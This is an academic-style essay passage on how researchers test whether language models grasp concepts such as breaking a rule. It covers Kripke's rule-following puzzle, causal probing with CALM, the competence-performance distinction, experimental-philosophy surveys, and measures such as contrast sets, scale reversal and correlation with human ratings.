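Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant addition. A researcher can accept only the weaker point that a finite record of answers fits many functions, and then prefer the simplest function that fits, as scientists usually do. Kripke denies that simplicity could make it true that someone means addition, but it may still be good evidence that they do. The evidence is weaker for a model than for a person, because people largely agree on which ways of continuing a pattern are natural, and nobody knows whether training a network favours the same ones.

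New cases can rule out particular rival explanations of a model's answers, but no number of cases will rule out all of them. Answering 125 to 68 + 57 rules out the original quus, but not a version that departs from addition at a thousand. Correct verdicts on new vignettes rule out simple look-up. Nunes and colleagues wrote some vignettes after their models' training cut-offs, and claim only that rote memorisation alone could not explain a match with people on them. Their new restaurant vignettes follow the scheme of the old ones, with a noisy dog, a service dog, a squawking parrot and a guest who brings no animal, so a model that had learned the scheme from published studies might still do well on them. Ten cases on which plausible generalisations disagree may teach a researcher more than a thousand chosen at random.

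### Features that matter only sometimes, and borderline cases

Many features matter only in combination with others, which is why the definition above classifies pairs of cases rather than features. In the restaurant, a customer's blindness matters, if at all, only when he has brought a dog. Plastic covers matter to Ana over muddy boots but not over clean bare feet, and the day of the week would matter if she banned shoes only at weekends. A researcher who put blindness on a fixed list of irrelevant features would mark a model down for making an exception for guide dogs, and one who listed it as relevant would do so for treating blind and sighted customers alike when neither has a dog. Researchers therefore have to vary each feature while holding the others fixed, and repeat this for several combinations of the others. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 512 such combinations for each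 feature, so researchers have to choose which to test, and their choice again reflects their own grasp of the concept.

Borderline cases cause more trouble, because they can make sensitivity and robustness incompatible. If someone glues a hundred layers of rubber, each a tenth of a millimetre thick, to the bottom of a sock, the result has a sole a centimetre thick and is arguably a shoe. A single layer never seems enough to turn something into a shoe, so each addition looks like an irrelevant difference. But a model or person that gave the same answer after every layer would classify the final object as not a shoe, and so would miss the relevant difference between it and the original sock. This is a version of the paradox of the heap, which philosophers have not agreed how to solve.

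Researchers can avoid the paradox without solving it by excluding borderline cases such as slippers, on the ground that neither verdict is correct, or by asking for ratings. A rating that rises from 1 to 7 over the hundred steps changes by an average of only 0.06 per step, so it is robust to each small difference and still reflects the large difference between the ends. A model that gives different verdicts on slippers in different runs is not making a mistake, and complete certainty about every slipper would be more reason for concern.

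### Testing what a model relies on

How someone classifies a dog that never barks can show whether they are sorting dogs or things that bark. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, propose looking for that kind of difference inside a language model. Their framework, CALM, rates a model as more competent at a task the more its behaviour depends on its internal representations of the properties that determine the right answer, which they call causal. It rates the model as less competent the more its behaviour depends on its representations of any other properties, which they call environmental.

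In one of their examples, the task is to choose between "is" and "are". Grammatical number is causal for this task because the verb must agree with the subject, while inserting "a genus of apes" after "orangutans" doesn't affect the answer. If the task is instead to name a kind to which orangutans belong, number becomes environmental, because "primate" is correct for one orangutan or several. The researcher records these relationships beforehand in a causal diagram, which shows how a competent speaker would answer if any of the properties changed. CALM therefore relies on experts to specify which properties matter. Where a task has several defensible diagrams, Davies and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each and keeping the highest score, which would suit Ana's rule well.

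If *M* is the model and *G* the diagram, the measure of competence is

*C* = the average, over inputs *x* and interventions *z*, of *S*(*M*(*x* | do(*z*)), *G*(*x* | do(*z*))).

Here *M*(*x* | do(*z*)) is the model's output after the researcher alters its internal state to encode the property values *z*, and *G*(*x* | do(*z*)) is the diagram's answer for the same change. *S* scores the similarity of the two from 0 to 1, so a perfectly competent model gets 1.

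Davies and colleagues tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models with little more than 100 million parameters each. They used 14 fill-in-the-blank tasks, each built on one relation between words. In the task about kinds, for example, the model has to supply "device" in "A laser is a device which creates coherent light". They treated the relation that defines a task as its only causal property and the other 13 relations as environmental. For each relation, they proceeded as follows:

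1. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to detect from the model's final layer whether the relation holds between the blank and a candidate word.
2. They nudged the numbers in that layer, each by at most 0.1, in the direction that would make the probe stop detecting the relation.
3. They let the model complete its prediction from the altered numbers.
4. They compared its most probable words with those it had given before. A competent model should replace all of them if the relation is the causal one and keep all of them if it is not.

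The nudging distinguishes this from ordinary probing. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), information that a researcher can decode from a model may play no causal role in its output.

BERT's competence score averaged 0.381 and RoBERTa's 0.334, although their accuracy on the tasks was nearly identical (0.3099 and 0.3094). CALM can therefore distinguish between models with similar accuracy. Davies and colleagues suggest that partial competence explains why such models can do well on one wording of a question and fail on another. They also found that the further one model led in competence on a task, the further it tended to lead in accuracy, but with only 14 tasks the correlation of 0.51 was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.064).

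The scores are hard to interpret. Davies and colleagues compare them with a baseline of 1/14, or about 0.07, which a model would get if every intervention changed all its answers. But a model whose answers never changed would get 13/14, or about 0.93, because it would be right about the 13 environmental relations and wrong only about the causal one. This model is the counterpart of the program that always answers yes, and its score is far higher than BERT's. Scoring by a difference in rates, as in the 20-pair example, would have given both baselines zero. The paper's scoring also ignores whether the model's original answers were correct, so it doesn't require changes to go in the right direction.

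An average as low as 0.381 also implies that interventions on the 13 supposedly irrelevant relations replaced around 60% or more of BERT's top answers. BERT may rely heavily on word associations that should not matter. Alternatively, some of those relations may be relevant after all. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a tree is made of bark tells us something about what kind of thing it is. The interventions may also have damaged more than their target. Davies and Khakzar's *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that with powerful interventions it is difficult to tell such damage from an effect of the target property.

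An intervention may also change properties other than its target. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how thoroughly an intervention changes its target (completeness) and how far it leaves another property alone (selectivity), both on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the intervention should have changed the number of the subject, "boy", but not the number of "keys". In the final layer, the kind of nudge used for CALM's main results scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity. A linear method called AlterRep scored 1.00 and 0.72 in that layer, but it was less reliable than the nudges in the first nine layers, and no method was reliable in every layer.

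Underdetermination also affects tests of a model's internal computation. CALM adapts an older test, in which a researcher swaps part of a model's internal state for the corresponding part from another input and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. The researcher needs a map between the model's state and the algorithm's variables to know which part to swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also found maps under which randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing, perfectly matched an algorithm for identifying who received something in a sentence. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but the test then misses any information that the model encodes non-linearly. Like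 the preference for plus over quus, the restriction is reasonable but depends on an assumption about what the model is likely to have learned.

The method could still add something to verdicts on Ana's rule if it were suitably restricted. A researcher could find a model's representations of dirt and of the day of the week, alter each one, and see whether only the change to the dirt representation affects the rating. Blockhead would fail this test because it has no representation of dirt to alter. But the researcher would need access to the model's internal states, which most developers of commercial models do not give to outsiders.

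## Which parts of human judgement belong to the concept

People sometimes answer in a hurry, misread vignettes or dislike the characters in them. Anyone who uses human answers as a standard of competence therefore has to decide which influences on those answers belong to the concept. Philosophers argued about this for surveys of people well before anyone gave the same vignettes to language models.

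### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar of her language, from performance, her use of that knowledge when she talks and listens. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue all affect performance. Someone who writes "the boots by the front door is wet" normally knows that "boots" takes a plural verb, and would correct the sentence on rereading it. A linguist who devised a grammatical rule to fit that sentence would be mistaking a slip for part of English grammar.

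Linguists disagree about how much competence and performance differ. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, think the gap is so wide that a speaker's utterances alone do not reveal her competence, while many other linguists think it is much narrower. A language model's training text is a record of human performance. Dupre argues that if the gap is wide, we may learn little about human competence from a model that has learned to predict such text. Some evidence also suggests that a model can get better at a language while becoming less like the people who speak it. Large models make hardly any grammatical mistakes, unlike people. Shain and colleagues found that a small version of GPT-2 predicted people's reading times for words better than the larger GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 is better at predicting the next word.

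In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, because attributing knowledge to a machine may seem to beg the question. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard in ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or be competent but fail because of nerves.

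This definition presupposes a standard of success. Arithmetic supplies one for addition, but people dispute the right verdict on Ana's new-shoes case. So we can't show that haste is a performance factor by pointing out that hasty people get that case wrong. We need an independent reason to trust the answers people give when they take their time.

### What "we would say"

Philosophers often support a claim about a concept by reporting what "we would say" about a case. Experimental philosophers treat these reports as predictions about how most non-specialists will answer, and test them with surveys. Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, argued that this misreads them. On his account, "we would say that Tom broke the rule" is a hypothesis about how people would answer if they were competent with the concept, considered the case in sufficiently ideal conditions,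 and let only semantic considerations influence them. He calls answers that meet these conditions robust intuitions and all others surface intuitions, and he objects that surveys collect surface intuitions.

Kauppinen's requirement of competence relies on another example of Kripke's. Some people regularly forget to carry when they add large numbers. They would accept the correction if someone showed them the missing digit, so it is far more plausible that they mean addition and get it wrong than that they mean a different function, "skaddition", and always compute it correctly. What people are disposed to say therefore doesn't determine what is correct, and Kauppinen thinks this holds for whole communities as well as for individuals. To pick out the competent respondents, a researcher has to judge which answers are right, and she can't do that by counting answers.

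Ideal conditions are those in which nothing distorts the judgement. Kauppinen, following Philip Pettit, thinks we can discover them from how people settle disagreements. People discount judgements about colour made in strange lighting and blame assigned in a rage, often including their own. Kauppinen also excludes hasty judgements and those that don't fit with the person's other uses of the concept. This provides the missing independent reason for calling something a performance factor. Haste is one if people who notice that they answered hastily would take the answer back.

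The semantic condition separates what is true from what would be odd or misleading to say. Gilbert Ryle observed that people discuss whether an action was voluntary only when it seems to have been someone's fault. Saying "I had lunch voluntarily yesterday" would be strange because it suggests that the speaker's other lunches were forced, but the statement would still be true.

Kauppinen applies all this to a survey by Shaun Nichols, who asked undergraduates about John, a psychopath who kills for money and says that he knows hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% answered that John really understands that it is wrong. Nichols took this as evidence against moral internalism, the view that our concept of a sincere moral judgement requires the person making it to have some motivation to act on it. Kauppinen replies that the same students might answer differently about a friend who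 claims to be convinced that eating meat is wrong but orders a steak. If so, someone should point out the apparent inconsistency, ask in what sense John "understands", and see which answer the students keep. A fully robust intuition is one that a respondent with endless patience would still have after talking to a "Super-Socrates", who never misleads anyone. Kauppinen says that in practice philosophers may also reflect alone, because they have spent their lives using these concepts and being corrected by others.

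He also argues from disagreement. If a student's answer doesn't reveal her concept of moral judgement, the survey is pointless. If it does, the 85% and the 15% have different concepts and are talking past each other, but they plainly disagree about John. An experimenter can say that the majority applies the shared concept correctly and the minority makes a mistake, but she needs some reason other than the majority's size to trust it, because majorities can be wrong.

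The dilemma leaves out the possibility that an answer can be fallible evidence about a concept, just as a thermometer that is sometimes wrong can still provide evidence about the temperature. But the demand for a reason to trust the majority seems right, and it applies directly to studies that score a model by its distance from the average human rating.

### Experiments that talk back

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The Past and Future of Experimental Philosophy*. They agree that robust intuitions are the ones worth having, and say that most experimental philosophers are already trying to collect them. But they deny that conversation and private reflection are the only ways to do so. A philosopher's informal conversations are mostly with friends, colleagues and students, and she may best remember the ones that support her theory. Researchers could instead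 hold the same conversation with many people under controlled conditions and compare the results.

Nichols and Knobe had already tried a short version of this. They described a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens. Most participants said that nobody there could be fully morally responsible, but most also said that a particular man who did something terrible there could be. The researchers then asked some of those who had given both answers how they would resolve the conflict.

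Nadelhoffer and Nahmias recommend that experimenters "go conditional" about which conditions are ideal. An experiment can establish what people say under specified conditions, and philosophers can then argue about whether those conditions reveal competence or distort it. This division of labour seems sensible, though it concedes to Kauppinen that no survey can settle the second question.

Nadelhoffer and Nahmias also defend ordinary surveys. Experimenters ask comprehension questions and exclude the people who fail them, vary the order of the cases, and ask for explanations afterwards. With a large enough sample, scattered inattention is very unlikely to produce a consistent result. But a large sample does not protect against widespread mistakes of one particular type, as Nadelhoffer and Nahmias acknowledge. Haste and anger can push most respondents the same way, and a larger sample would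 then only measure the distortion more precisely. It is better to vary the suspected factor deliberately and see what changes.

### Four seconds or fifteen

Flanagan and colleagues did this by varying how quickly people answered, in an experiment that Nunes and colleagues describe. Participants judged whether someone had broken a rule in cases that crossed violations of its text with violations of its purpose, as in the example of Ana's flat. One group had to answer within 4 seconds, while the other had to wait 15 seconds before answering and justify each answer in a short paragraph. A practice round got participants used to the timing. The hurried participants judged eight cases each and the delayed ones four. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests suggest at least about 1,800 judgements in total.

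The weight of each factor is the amount by which violating it raised the share of people who said the rule was broken. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first two. Adding the weights gives the gap in that share between cases that violate both text and purpose and cases that violate neither. Subtracting the weight of purpose from the weight of text gives the gap between cases that violate only the text and cases that violate only the purpose.

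| | Answer within 4 seconds | Answer after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of text | 0.476 | 0.657 |
| Weight of purpose | 0.386 | 0.242 |
| Gap between cases like the dirty boots and cases like the clean feet | 0.862 | 0.899 |
| Gap between cases like the new shoes and cases like the dirty feet | 0.090 | 0.415 |

Both changes in weight were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Haste made very little difference where text and purpose agree. The gap between clear violations and clear compliance was about 86 percentage points for hurried participants and 90 for delayed participants. The difference was large in the conflicting cases, where hurried participants were only 9 points more likely to condemn someone who violated the text than someone who defeated the purpose, compared with about 42 points for delayed participants.

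Nunes and colleagues presume that time pressure deprives people of the mental resources to apply the concept competently. Earlier research suggested that a delay gives people time to suppress an immediate moral reaction. The visitor with filthy feet has been inconsiderate, and someone with 4 seconds to answer may condemn him for that before checking what Ana forbade. If this is right, the delayed answers are closer to the concept, and a competent model should put much more weight on text than on purpose.

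Alternatively, the setting may be part of how the concept works. People may properly weigh text and purpose differently depending on the circumstances, perhaps including how long they have to decide. Nunes and colleagues note that other experiments have found several further factors that strengthen the influence of text or of purpose. They also allow that the effect of time might come from "resource rational" processes, which make good use of limited time and attention. For example, a park keeper with seconds to decide about a van at the gate may do well to ask whether it will cause any harm and consider the exact wording of the sign later. On this reading, neither column of the table is a distorted version of the other, and there is no single pair of weights for a model to match.

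The figures for the clear cases are evidence against the idea that hurried people become unable to apply the concept at all, but not against the version with a moral reaction, which predicts difficulty only where that reaction and the text conflict. Purpose also kept a weight of 0.242 after the delay, so haste can't be the only reason it matters to people. Longer deliberation doesn't always lead people to follow the text either. For example, the Irish Court of Appeal rejected the literal reading of "continuous residence", presumably after deliberating for longer than the 15-second delay.

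Two features of the design make it hard to choose between the readings. The delayed group also had to justify their answers, which may be why they gave more weight to the text, since it is easier to quote a rule than to defend a view about its purpose. And both a time limit and a compulsory 15-second pause are unusual, so a difference between the groups doesn't show which one departs from ordinary judgement. A better test, based on Kauppinen's criterion, would be to show the hurried participants their answers again, without a time limit, and ask whether they stand by them. If most of them withdrew their verdicts on the dirty feet, those verdicts would be performance errors by the participants' own standards.

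Haste is the more natural explanation, if only because most people would rather have their own case decided by someone who had time to think, but these data do not establish it. Whether a model should copy the shift when its prompt mentions a time limit is a separate question, because mentioning the limit does not make the model answer faster.

### Harming and helping the environment

The dispute about intentional action is older and has the same structure. In 2003 Joshua Knobe gave people in Central Park a story in which the vice-president of a company proposes a new programme that will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. 82% of respondents said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In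 an otherwise identical version with "help" in place of "harm", 77% said that he did not help the environment intentionally. Philosophers call this asymmetry the side-effect effect.

It surprised them because on all the standard theories of intentional action, despite their many differences, whether someone did something intentionally depends only on his state of mind. The chairman foresees the side effect in both versions and is equally indifferent to it, so on those theories the two stories form an irrelevant pair, and a competent person should give the same verdict on both. Knobe concluded that the theories are wrong about the ordinary concept, and that moral considerations play a role in it. If he is right, this is a relevant pair. A model that changed its answer between the two stories would gain a point for sensitivity on Knobe's view and lose one for robustness on the standard view.

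Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, and because saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally would suggest that he is blameless. The effect would then depend on what the answer implies in conversation, as with Ryle's lunches. Kauppinen thinks surveys are a poor way to test this, since it isn't clear whom respondents think they are talking to. Alfred Mele thought that people mistakenly assume that anyone who is morally responsible for an outcome must have brought it about intentionally. He predicted that reminding them of ordinary recklessness would lead them to give up this assumption, and with it their verdict on the chairman.

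Knobe and Nadelhoffer each tested Mele's prediction. Participants first read about a drunk driver who kills someone, and nearly all of them judged that he was to blame but had not killed his victim intentionally. They then read about a harmful side effect of the kind Knobe had used, and answered much as earlier participants had without first reading about the driver. Nadelhoffer and Nahmias take this as evidence against both rival explanations. It is fairly good evidence against Mele's, because the participants had just shown that they could separate blame from intention. It also weakens the conversational explanation, since people who have just blamed a driver for an unintended death have less reason to worry that answering "no" would imply that the chairman was not to blame.

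However, the experiment removes only a mistaken belief. Anger at the chairman could still distort the verdict of someone who has no false beliefs about responsibility. Kauppinen mentions that a desire to blame might explain such answers, and reminding people of a drunk driver probably doesn't make them less angry.

Nichols and Ulatowski asked participants to explain their answers, sorted the explanations, and suggested that there may be two concepts of intentional action, one concerning the agent's motive and the other what he foresaw. This could explain why people disagree about the chairman, but it does not by itself explain the asymmetry. The chairman foresaw both side effects and aimed at neither, so anyone who consistently used one of these concepts would give the same answer to both stories. Something, perhaps the harm itself, must lead some people to use foresight in one story and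 motive in the other. This leaves open whether that influence belongs to the concept.

This evidence, all of it from 2007 or earlier, slightly favours Knobe's reading. People didn't change their minds when given what his critics said would make them do so. But they were given only one reminder, which is much less than a conversation with Super-Socrates.

### Excusing people and blaming machines

We readily blame a person's wrong answer on tiredness or a misread question, but we may conclude from the same answer that a model never had the concept. Cameron Buckner calls this kind of bias "anthropofabulation", which means measuring non-human performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* gives the example of expecting a network to be nearly perfect on a grammar test before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring the errors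 that people make.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models almost entirely in one direction, readily pointing out that a good score doesn't prove competence but seldom considering that a bad one doesn't disprove it. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, in which the verb must agree with a much earlier noun. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

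The way a researcher tests a model can also hide its competence. Hu and Frank tested models on the difference between "every child has studied" and the ungrammatical "every child have studied". They asked a model which sentence was better, and separately compared the probabilities it gave to the two. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so some of the failures came from requiring an explicit judgement about grammar. The amount of computation matters as well. One experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and then had to get larger jars. After a few rounds of internal processing, the model favoured "jars". With more rounds and nothing else changed, it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.

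Neural networks can make errors roughly like human slips. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A network could develop a general method for solving these problems and still get new ones wrong, because answers memorised earlier in training interfered with the method. Its wrong answers alone would not have revealed the method, but its performance improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

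These examples don't justify every excuse for a model's failure. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity. This standard is reasonable, but "equally good" has to exclude explanations invented afterwards, since some distraction or awkward wording could explain almost any mistake. The excuses above are convincing because performance improved when researchers removed the supposed obstacle. We would want the same kind of evidence from a person who says she overlooked the word "barefoot".

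It can also be unclear whether something a task demands is part of the competence being tested or an obstacle to showing it. Webb and colleagues reported that models matched or surpassed average human performance on letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this answer, and point out that people also have to keep count but find it less disruptive. A critic could reply that keeping track of positions is part of understanding the analogy, so difficulty with counting doesn't excuse the models' failure.

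Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model that succeeds by a nonhuman method can't really be competent. They grant that storing a table of sums is not competence at addition, but they count a general method for adding as competence even if no person has ever added that way. Their objection also applies to the weights in Flanagan and colleagues' experiment, since a model might reach the delayed group's verdicts without having any moral reaction to suppress. That alone would be no reason to mark it down.

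The opposite mistake is to see human abilities in a model too easily. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn that this tendency, anthropomorphism, is deeply ingrained among researchers too. Excluding a model's failed runs too generously can encourage it. In their first experiment, Nunes and colleagues discarded people and model runs that failed the same attention check. Three of the 118 people who finished the survey failed, while the discarded answers for GPT-4o amount to 62 of 240 runs, about a quarter. Although applying the same rule to both is fair in one way, a person who fails the check was probably not paying attention, and it is much less clear what failure means for a model. If the model had trouble only with the answer format, dropping those runs is harmless. But if it sometimes fails to follow what it reads, that limits how well it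 would apply Ana's rule, and dropping those runs makes it look more competent than it is.

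## How competence and human-likeness are measured

Researchers can't tell from one rating of one visitor what a person or a model based it on, so they vary the possible influences independently and see which ones change the answers. They usually use the same data to measure both competence and human-likeness.

### Crossing the factors

Vignette studies usually have a factorial design, in which the researcher writes a vignette for every combination of the factors. A visitor can violate or respect the text of Ana's rule and violate or respect its purpose, which gives four cases. Nunes and colleagues combined these cases with four rules, about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals, to get 16 vignettes. They used both the published versions and a matching set of their own, so averaging the answers to each vignette gave 32 cell means for people and 32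 for each model.

The weight of the text is the average of the two cells that violate it minus the average of the two that don't. Purpose can't distort this figure, because each pair contains one case that violates the purpose and one that respects it. The weight of purpose works the same way. The interaction measures how far the effect of one violation depends on the presence of the other, and it equals both − text only − purpose only + neither. Together these numbers reproduce the four cell means exactly:

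rating = *m* + *a*·*t* + *b*·*p* + *i*·*t*·*p*

Here *m* is the average of the four cells, *a* and *b* are the weights of text and purpose, and *i* is the interaction. The value of *t* is ½ if the visitor violates the text and −½ if not, and *p* is defined the same way for purpose.

The weights can mislead without the interaction. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who counts only acts that violate both text and purpose would rate the dirty boots 7 and the other three visitors 1. Someone who counts acts that violate either would rate the clean feet 1 and the other three visitors 7. They disagree about the new shoes and the dirty feet, yet text and purpose each have a weight of 3 for both people. Only the interaction distinguishes them, since it is 6 for the person who requires both violations and −6 for the person who requires just one. Small interactions are less reliable, because a rating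 already close to 7 has little room to rise when a second violation is added.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A model might produce sensible weights only by reacting to words such as "dirty". This problem predates ChatGPT. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe a well-known collection of inference problems in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where one sentence follows from another, so a program could score well by spotting those words.

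Gardner and colleagues had experts edit test items by hand, changing as little as possible but enough to change the right answer. For example, a true caption about two chow dogs becomes false of the same picture if "dogs" is changed to "cats" or "two" to "three". The edited items form a contrast set, which extends the older idea of a minimal pair, two cases that differ in one respect. Models performed worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25% in some of the ten collections tested. Gardner and colleagues also score consistency, which gives credit for a set only if the model gets every item in it right. If a model gets 90% of single items right and its errors are independent, it will get all the items in a set of four right only 66% of the time.

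Minimal pairs also reveal failures that agreement with people on published cases can hide. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on 30 published moral scenarios, and the models reproduced people's judgements. But when the researchers changed a few words, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated both about equally. None of the four models is recent, but the test was a good one because a model that repeats the usual answer to a familiar scenario will miss the change.

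Testing robustness requires changes to the input that should not affect the answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*, using three kinds of test borrowed from software engineering. A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, so the answer should stay the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in one direction or leave it unchanged. The researchers applied these tests to programs that judge whether a comment is positive or negative. Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that replaced one place name with another. It also gave a noticeably more positive score in 34.6% of the tests that added a rude remark such as "You are lame."

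Invariance and directional tests don't require the researcher to know the correct answer to either case. This is very useful for Ana's rule, where people dispute the right rating for the new shoes. Everyone, including the person who goes by the text alone, can accept that the rating should not fall when the new shoes become dirty. The program that always answers yes would pass both kinds of test, but it would fail minimum functionality tests because it is wrong about the clean feet.

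### Instructions, scales and memory

A model's answers might also depend on how the instructions are phrased. To check for this, Nunes and colleagues used four system prompts in their second experiment, two short and two with detailed directions about the format of the answer. If text and purpose keep the same weights under all four prompts, those weights can't be due to any single phrasing.

Researchers disagree about how much phrasing affects current models. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers reworded multiple-choice questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods. Across seven models and 12 prompt templates, rigid scoring programs often rejected correct answers that used a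 synonym. When another language model scored the answers, scores varied much less between templates. Rejected synonyms can't explain why a model's rating of the new shoes changes from 6 to 2, because the rating is a number.

More recent tests mostly suggest that models' verdicts hold up when prompts are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a language model to rewrite 285 prompts, kept the 262 rewrites that two judges accepted as equivalent in meaning, and detected no statistically reliable change in the choices of any of the four models tested. The check on meaning is important because changing a single letter can turn a trap for stray cats into a trap for stray rats, and people judge the two very differently. Phrasing may matter more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored the novelty of the results.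 One model, Mistral Large 4, had average scores ranging from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of practically the same request. Large recent models probably keep most of their verdicts when the wording changes, but there are enough exceptions that researchers should test the particular model they are using.

Reversing the response scale rules out another explanation, that certain words in a vignette prompt certain numbers regardless of what the numbers mean. Suppose a model prints 7 whenever a visitor wears shoes. The model looks like a strict textualist if 7 means "strongly agree" that the visitor broke the rule, but when the scale is reversed so that 7 means "strongly disagree", the same answer counts as a judgment that the visitor complied. Converting the reversed ratings back and then averaging the two versions cancels out the habit.

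Reversing the order of the answer options can change a model's answers. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation about a thousand times. It answered as a conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as a liberal in 99.3% of runs after they reversed the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that flipping the scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length, equivalent to 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), option order mostly made little difference, but GPT-5 mini favoured the last-listed option by 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions and the first-listed option by 15.8 points in a more open format.

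Researchers can reverse a scale in several ways, which test different things. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) used versions that reverse the order of the labels, the numbers attached to them, or both. Nunes and colleagues changed "1 – Strongly disagree" to "1 – Strongly agree" and so on up the scale, which changed both the position and the number of each label. The reversal affected the models' answers, but it is hard to say whether the new positions or the new numbers were responsible. Text and purpose still influenced the answers in the expected direction.

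Reversing the scale cannot detect a tendency to agree with any statement, because a model with that tendency chooses "agree" wherever it appears. Psychologists look for this tendency by including statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am tidy" and "I am messy". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared the two kinds of statement in personality questionnaires and other instruments across 56 models, and concluded that response bias rather than any underlying trait explains most of the apparent consistency of their answers. A constant tendency to agree distorts a factorial experiment less than a questionnaire, because it raises all four cells by the same amount. This changes *m* but neither of the weights, unless ratings reach the end of the scale.

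Finally, cases written after a model's training cut-off rule out the recall of stored answers, but later models may have seen them. Nunes and colleagues had already put their new vignettes online when they ran their second experiment with newer models, and they no longer claim that the vignettes were new to those models. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, looked for unfamiliar cases in another way, by searching a large public collection of web text for 798 adjective-noun combinations, such as "fake crowd". They found no occurrence of 180 of them. The web text was only a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers had not disclosed. Nearly all the models did about as well with the absent combinations as with the common ones.

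### Comparing averages

The most common measure of human-likeness is the correlation between people's cell means and the model's. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means the model's ratings are above its own average in the cells where people's are above theirs.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violates both (dirty boots) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Violates text only (new shoes) | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Violates purpose only (dirty feet) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
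| Violates neither (clean feet) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Weight of text | 3.35 | 5.5 |
| Weight of purpose | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The correlation between the model's ratings and people's is about 0.92, which most researchers would call excellent, but purpose hardly affects the model's ratings. People give the text about twice as much weight as the purpose, while the model gives the text 11 times as much weight as the purpose. The model's ratings are within half a point of people's in the boots and clean-feet cases, but differ by 1.8 and 1.6 points in the two cases where text and purpose conflict.

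Some geometry explains why the correlation doesn't reflect this. People's weights can be drawn as an arrow that goes 3.35 units along a text axis and 1.75 along a purpose axis, and the model's as an arrow that goes 5.5 and 0.5. Because the interactions are small here, the correlation is practically the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. That angle is about 22 degrees, and the cosine falls very slowly as an angle grows from zero, so the correlation stays high. Even a program that ignored purpose would have a correlation of 0.89 with these people. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the correlation, so a model could halve or double both weights without changing it.

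Rank correlation is even less sensitive to differences between people and model, because it considers only the order of the cells. It is exactly 1 in the example, because people and model put the four visitors in the same order. *AlienBench* therefore also reports the mean absolute difference, which is about 1.1 points here. Nunes and colleagues report a median correlation of about 0.91 over 16 cells at a time, but the weights could still differ considerably. A reader has to look at the weights as well, which also show how people and model differ, while a correlation or an average difference does not.

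### Comparing whole distributions

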